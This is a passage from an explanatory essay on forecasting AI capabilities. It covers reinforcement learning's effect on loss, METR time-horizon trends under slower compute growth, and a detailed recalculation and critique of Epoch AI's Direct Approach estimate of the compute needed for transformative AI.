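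The omission can be large because moving compute out of pretraining hardly changes the loss. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget for the smallest model tested grew. According to the Chinchilla refit, cutting pretraining compute by 32% at Chinchilla's scale would raise the loss by only about 0.011 nats. The model would look slightly worse by its loss, even if the added reinforcement learning had greatly improved its scores.

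A curve that links loss to ability in older models, which had little reinforcement learning, would thus tend to overestimate the pretraining compute needed for a given ability. The extent of this effect is uncertain. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the chance that the chess models solved a puzzle on the first try, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of solving it within sixteen tries. More pretraining often improved the sixteen-try success rate more than reinforcement learning did. The straight line also can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually predict success rates above 100%.

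### Task length as a forecast without loss

Task length, unlike a benchmark score, has no maximum. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Extending this trend forecasts ability directly, without a loss curve, floor or sigmoid. The trend also includes gains from reinforcement learning and better data, so they don't need separate terms.

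Training compute also grew exponentially over those years, so the trend may depend on growth that can't continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that it does, in three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress depends on compute too.
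3. Compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, which in this model is possible only if the horizon is a power law in effective compute. Its growth rate is then proportional to that of compute.

If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

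The estimated exponent is 0.454, so with algorithms held fixed, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours would take 4.9 orders of magnitude more compute. That would take about seven years at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, but only a little over four on the seven-month doubling trend. Better algorithms make up the difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 a year. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, this implies a doubling every 6.4 months. They used the same model to estimate algorithmic progress, so the close match isn't independent confirmation.

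Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used much the same algorithms at every size. A single slope fitted the data reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude in compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Llama models of every size trained on the same text, so the larger and smaller ones were not equally close to compute-optimal. The fit improved when they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. The horizons for the Qwen models were estimates based on benchmark scores. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

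The second step is the most contestable because it assumes that compute is the only input to algorithmic research. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and speed up their own improvement. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut growth in the horizon by about 45%. The forecast could change much more if the model included AI researchers, because the supply of research labour would then grow with the ability being forecast.

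## Compute estimates for transformative AI built on an extrapolated loss curve

Benchmarks link loss to ability only for abilities that existing models already have to some degree, so they can't be used to find the loss that transformative AI would require. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, instead estimated how low the loss would have to be before an expert could no longer tell a model's writing from a person's. They then used a scaling law to convert that loss into training compute. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls this the Direct Approach.

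Its central assumption is that a model is competent at a task if its output can't be told apart from an expert's. Suppose a grandmaster has to watch 250 moves before telling a chess program from another grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the program must play at roughly grandmaster level. The reverse doesn't hold, because a Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would make. Competence therefore doesn't require perfect imitation of experts, and Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper bound on the compute needed.

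### From reducible loss to a number of tokens

If the fitted floor equals the entropy of the text, the reducible loss R is the KL divergence per token, so it also measures how much evidence each token gives a judge trying to tell the model from a person.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the model and the person are to write each token. The judge starts with even odds, takes the log of the ratio between the two probabilities at each token, and adds it to a running total. At 90% confidence either way, the total has reached ln 9 or −ln 9, which is 2.20 or −2.20, and the judge stops. A judge who is right nine times in ten finishes with an average of 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats of evidence for the truth. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the average length of text required:

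n ≈ 1.76/R.

This is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Its basic form assumes independent samples, but each word in a text depends on the words before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as stationary and ergodic, though they acknowledge that real language is neither. Stationary means that its statistics stay the same throughout, and ergodic means that they can all be estimated from one long enough sample.

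Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.16 nats, so an ideal judge would need only about 11 tokens to identify its writing. Human judges are much worse at this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people gather evidence more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant slowdown factor, s, which gives

n ≈ 1.76·s/R.

A slowdown of 50 has the same effect, on average, as a judge noticing only one clue in fifty. With the default median slowdown of 53.1, Chinchilla could pass as human for about 600 tokens. A model trained by the same recipe with 10^27 FLOP could pass for about 2,200 tokens, or about 1,700 words.

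Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues at Epoch AI to estimate the slowdown. The pooled distribution has a 15th percentile of 9.85 and an 85th percentile of 289. Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed measuring the slowdown with an experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure of its source, with rewards for speed and good calibration. Comparing their stopping points with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown, and repeating the test on other kinds of text would show whether the slowdown is constant.

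The required length also came from colleagues' estimates, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 3,129 and 141,714 tokens. Epoch AI chose scientific writing as the task because it expects AI that automates research to be transformative. It estimates that the average paper is about 5,600 tokens long, so the geometric midpoint of the range, about 21,000 tokens, is nearly four times the length of a paper.

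### The central case

For a length of 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53.1, the ideal judge must need at least 21,000/53.1, or 395, tokens. The reducible loss can then be at most 1.76/395, or 0.0044, nats per token, which is about 1/36 of Chinchilla's.

The last step is to find the compute, C, at which the curve reaches this target. With compute split optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss is a single power law in C. The compute estimate depends heavily on which fit supplies the constants.

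| Constants | Reducible loss | Compute for 0.0044 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the exponents rounded as printed | 1,071 × C^(−0.1535) | 1 × 10^35 FLOP |
| Original, unrounded | 1,075 × C^(−0.1548) | 6 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Refit | 2,709 × C^(−0.1783) | 3 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Refit with the five outliers restored | 5,534 × C^(−0.1969) | 9 × 10^30 FLOP |

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which Barnett also co-wrote, lowers the requirement by a factor of about 200. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, from May 2024, describes replacing the original constants with the refitted ones in a copy of the notebook that Epoch AI published with the report. This lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^34 FLOP. Both figures are higher than the central case here, probably because the notebook uses different estimates of the slowdown and the required length.

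The 2023 report's formula for the best model size needs a correction before the calculation is repeated. The factor G should be (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), but the report omits the exponent 1/(α+β). With the original constants, this error raises the compute by less than 1%. With the refit, it makes the model 1.8 times too large and raises the compute by 14%.

The refit's estimate also requires about 23,000 trillion training tokens, 76 times the effective stock of public text. Training on only that stock would incur a data penalty of at least 0.011 nats, so no model, however large, could pass as human for 9,000 tokens or more.

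### A target smaller than the error in the floor

The refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about seven times the target of 0.0044 nats. The original and refitted floors differ by 28 times the target.

These comparisons don't make the estimate meaningless, because the formula for compute contains the reducible loss but not the floor. The floor still affects the answer through the exponent. Raising the floor by one standard error, 0.03 nats, while holding the curve's height and slope fixed at 10^20 FLOP, makes the exponent steeper and lowers the requirement from 3 × 10^32 to 7 × 10^31 FLOP. Lowering the floor by the same amount raises the requirement to 1 × 10^33 FLOP. Each shift changes the estimate by about 0.6 orders of magnitude. Lowering the floor to its original value would raise the requirement to about 10^35 FLOP, which is enough to explain the whole difference between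 the two fits.

A mismatch between the floor and the entropy of text affects the estimate far more. Suppose the refitted curve is exactly right, but the entropy is 0.03 nats below the curve's floor because of a limited context window or some other fixed feature of the recipe. The KL divergence then never falls below 0.03 nats, however much compute goes into training. A human judge with a slowdown of 53.1 would recognise the model's writing after about 3,100 tokens, slightly below the bottom of the range for the required length, so no amount of compute would reach the target.

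### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their values in the refit's central case, which gives 3 × 10^32 FLOP. The ranges for length and slowdown run from the 15th to the 85th percentile. The floor varies by one standard error in each direction, which covers nearly the same share of a normal distribution. The range for the judge's confidence is only illustrative.

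| Input | Range, from least compute to most | Compute required | Span in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required length | 3,129 to 141,714 tokens | 6 × 10^27 to 1 × 10^37 FLOP | 9.3 |
| Human slowdown | 289 to 9.85 | 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^36 FLOP | 8.2 |
| Judge's confidence | 99% to 80% | 1 × 10^30 to 2 × 10^34 FLOP | 4.1 |
| Fitted constants | refit with outliers to original fit | 9 × 10^30 to 6 × 10^34 FLOP | 3.8 |
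| Floor, with the slope kept | 0.03 nats higher to 0.03 lower | 7 × 10^31 to 1 × 10^33 FLOP | 1.2 |

Length and slowdown matter most because the scaling law magnifies any error in them. If the required length is set ten times too short, the compute estimate is too low by 5.6 orders of magnitude under the refit and 6.5 under the original constants. Setting the slowdown ten times too high causes the same underestimate, because a lower slowdown means a better judge, which makes the task harder for the model and raises the compute required.

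Convergence Analysis found the same sensitivity in the arrival dates from Epoch AI's online version of the model. The median date was 2033 with the default inputs. Multiplying the required length by ten moved it to 2057. Assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than the ideal moved it to 2076.

Barnett and Besiroglu also think the required length may be a larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law. That is right for the inputs in the table, but all of them assume one power law continues to the target. The Chinchilla runs end near 10^22 FLOP, so the refit's estimate lies 10.4 orders of magnitude beyond the data, and the original fit's estimate lies 12.8 beyond it. Halving the refit's exponent from 10^24 FLOP onward would raise the requirement to 8 × 10^40 FLOP, while doubling it would lower the requirement to 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That range spans 12.7 orders of magnitude, more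 than the range for any input in the table.

Changing the formula can change the compute estimate even more. Under the law that Bryant and Liu fitted to the Chinchilla runs, the reducible loss at 10^31 FLOP is still about 0.09 nats, twenty times the target of 0.0044 nats. The law reaches that target at roughly 10^45 FLOP.

Epoch AI's online model allows for some uncertainty in the scaling law by drawing α and β from normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.05, but it never changes the form of the law. With the original constants, changing β alone by one standard deviation moves the central estimate from about 10^35 FLOP down to 10^32 or up to 10^39. This range is wider than the training runs support, because the constants of a fit vary together. Raising β from 0.28 to 0.33 without changing B would lower the predicted loss at 100 billion tokens by 0.25 nats, and the curve would no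 longer pass near the data.

### The published distribution and its update

Barnett and Besiroglu combined the distributions for length and slowdown with the original Chinchilla constants. Repeating the calculation with the percentiles above gives a median of about 6 × 10^34 FLOP and an 80% interval from about 10^26 to 4 × 10^43. They present their method as an alternative to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors, which estimate the compute required from brains and evolution. Their 90% interval spans nearly 23 orders of magnitude, compared with over 20 for the biological anchors.

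About 30% of that distribution is above 2 × 10^38 FLOP, which is more compute than anyone could use to train a model. *GATE*, a later economic model from Epoch AI, assumes by default that heat and energy limit all the computers on Earth to that amount per year. Better algorithms could lower some of these compute requirements enough to make training possible.

At the other end, about 8% of the distribution lies below 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. This part had to change because no run of that size had produced transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu decided against deleting everything below 10^25 and rescaling the rest, because the probability would then jump from zero to its full height at exactly 10^25. That jump would be wrong because the failure of a 10^25 FLOP run is also evidence against slightly larger requirements, such as 2 × 10^25.

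One approach is to model the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely each year as training runs grow. In Epoch AI's version, the yearly rate is (C/C_req)^0.3, where C is the size of the largest runs and C_req is the compute that transformative AI requires. The evidence is that transformative AI did not arrive in eight years with the largest runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 or one year at 10^25.

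If the requirement were 10^25 FLOP, the chance of seeing nothing in those eleven years would be 22%. The chance would be 82% for 10^28, almost 100% for 10^35, and practically zero for 10^22. The update multiplies the prior probability of each requirement by this chance. It removes about 12% of the total probability, nearly all of it below 10^30 FLOP, so it has little effect on the upper half of the distribution. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 0.3, rather than estimating it, to set how smoothly the update fades at higher requirements.

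In July 2023, Epoch AI made another adjustment because the method gives an upper bound, not a central estimate. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30, and 10^39 became 10^35. Epoch AI judged that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that deep learning on text remains the dominant approach. The central case of 6 × 10^34 falls to about 10^32 under this rule, a larger change than the refit made.

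The online model then compares the compute requirement with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. Its published results give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI describes these results as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as the authors' overall view.

Outside forecasters have been more cautious, but they have not tested the part of the model that uses the loss curve. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, put answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament into the model. Some of the 169 participants, including 14 to 19 experts per question, had forecast growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, but participants were not asked about the compute requirement. The model's median arrival year moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' answers, and to 2065 with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting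 records.

Those answers are now old, and their spending forecasts look far too low. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6% to 11% a year, whereas training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Even with their inputs, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' own forecast was 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Most of them probably rejected the model's assumptions.

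### Whether the upper bound holds

An ideal judge can use any difference between a model and a person, including punctuation habits, so much of the remaining loss may be unrelated to research ability. Barnett and Besiroglu reply that this makes their figure too high, as expected of an upper bound. The slowdown factor also accounts for part of this effect, since human judges overlook most small differences. Developers can lower the actual compute requirement further by training models to solve problems instead of only imitating text.

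This reply works only if the other errors don't push the estimate up. Nuño Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), liked the approach but described its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The main condition is that the scaling law continues to hold. He noted that the law has four adjustable constants besides the floor, and expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether it holds at larger scales. If loss falls more slowly than the law predicts, the true compute requirement could be far above the supposed bound.

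The choice of task could also make the figure too low. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curve to general text, mostly from the web, and Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that it strictly applies only to the models and dataset in that study. The curve for scientific papers may have a different floor and exponents. Researchers also run experiments and collect data, and a model that has learned to write convincing papers has not necessarily learned to do either. Epoch AI answers that producing papers as good as real ones would require nearly all the skills of research. That is more plausible if the judge can check the results rather than only read the text.

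The method compares what the model writes with what people write, not the model's loss with a person's. Some critics misread this and object that the floor is not a human level of performance, since people predict the next token worse than even small language models do. A better objection is that the fitted floor may not be the entropy of text, in which case the reducible loss is not the KL divergence that the judge's test requires.

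Sempere also worried about models that write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring mistake. The formula assumes that evidence builds up gradually, so that the judge stops at almost exactly 90% confidence, but one such mistake can make a doubtful judge certain. Barnett and Besiroglu's use of the loss adds to this problem, because a model's loss measures how well it predicts human text, whereas the judge reads text that the model wrote. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance at each token of writing something that people write once in a billion tokens. This adds only about 0.001 nats to its loss, well below the target of 0.0044. Yet a judge who knew what to look for would catch the model after 1,000 tokens on average, not 21,000.

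He was also unconvinced by the slowdown factor. Judges who always updated too slowly could notice this and correct for it, so he expected people to make errors as well, sometimes taking a clue for the model as a clue for the human. These errors would slow judges down far more than missed clues would. A judge who misses 98% of the clues needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge. A judge who takes 49% of them as evidence for the wrong side has the same small average gain from each clue, but needs about 2,500 times as much text to be right 90% of the time, because the errors add so much noise. Judges who make such errors would be easier to fool, which would lower the compute requirement.

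Sempere asked whether the ergodicity assumption can hold for texts that report new discoveries, since these differ from everything written before them. He was unsure how much this matters and accepted the assumption as a reasonable way to make the problem tractable.

### Better algorithms and later estimates

All of these figures are based on the training methods of 2022. Epoch AI accounts for progress since then by counting effective compute, the amount the older methods would need to achieve the same result. Its baseline assumption is that methods improve at the historical rate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A decade at that rate would reduce the refit's 3 × 10^32 FLOP to 3 × 10^28 FLOP of actual computation.

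This answers the objection that algorithms change, but only if each improvement is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *GATE* that it may not be, since one innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and a factor of ten for a very large one. A change that lowers the loss floor is harder still to express as a multiple of compute, because it lets a model reach losses that the old recipe could not reach with any amount of compute.

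The two authors' later estimates differ from the figure their method produced. In May 2023, Barnett centred his personal estimate on about 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He set it below the Direct Approach's result because that result was an upper bound.

Both he and Besiroglu were core contributors to *GATE*, which simulates how AI automation would affect the economy. By default, it sets the training requirement at 10^36.5 effective FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The number comes from Cotra's biological anchors, the model that the Direct Approach was meant to improve on. *GATE*'s target is more demanding than the Direct Approach's, since the AI must be able to automate every task in the economy.
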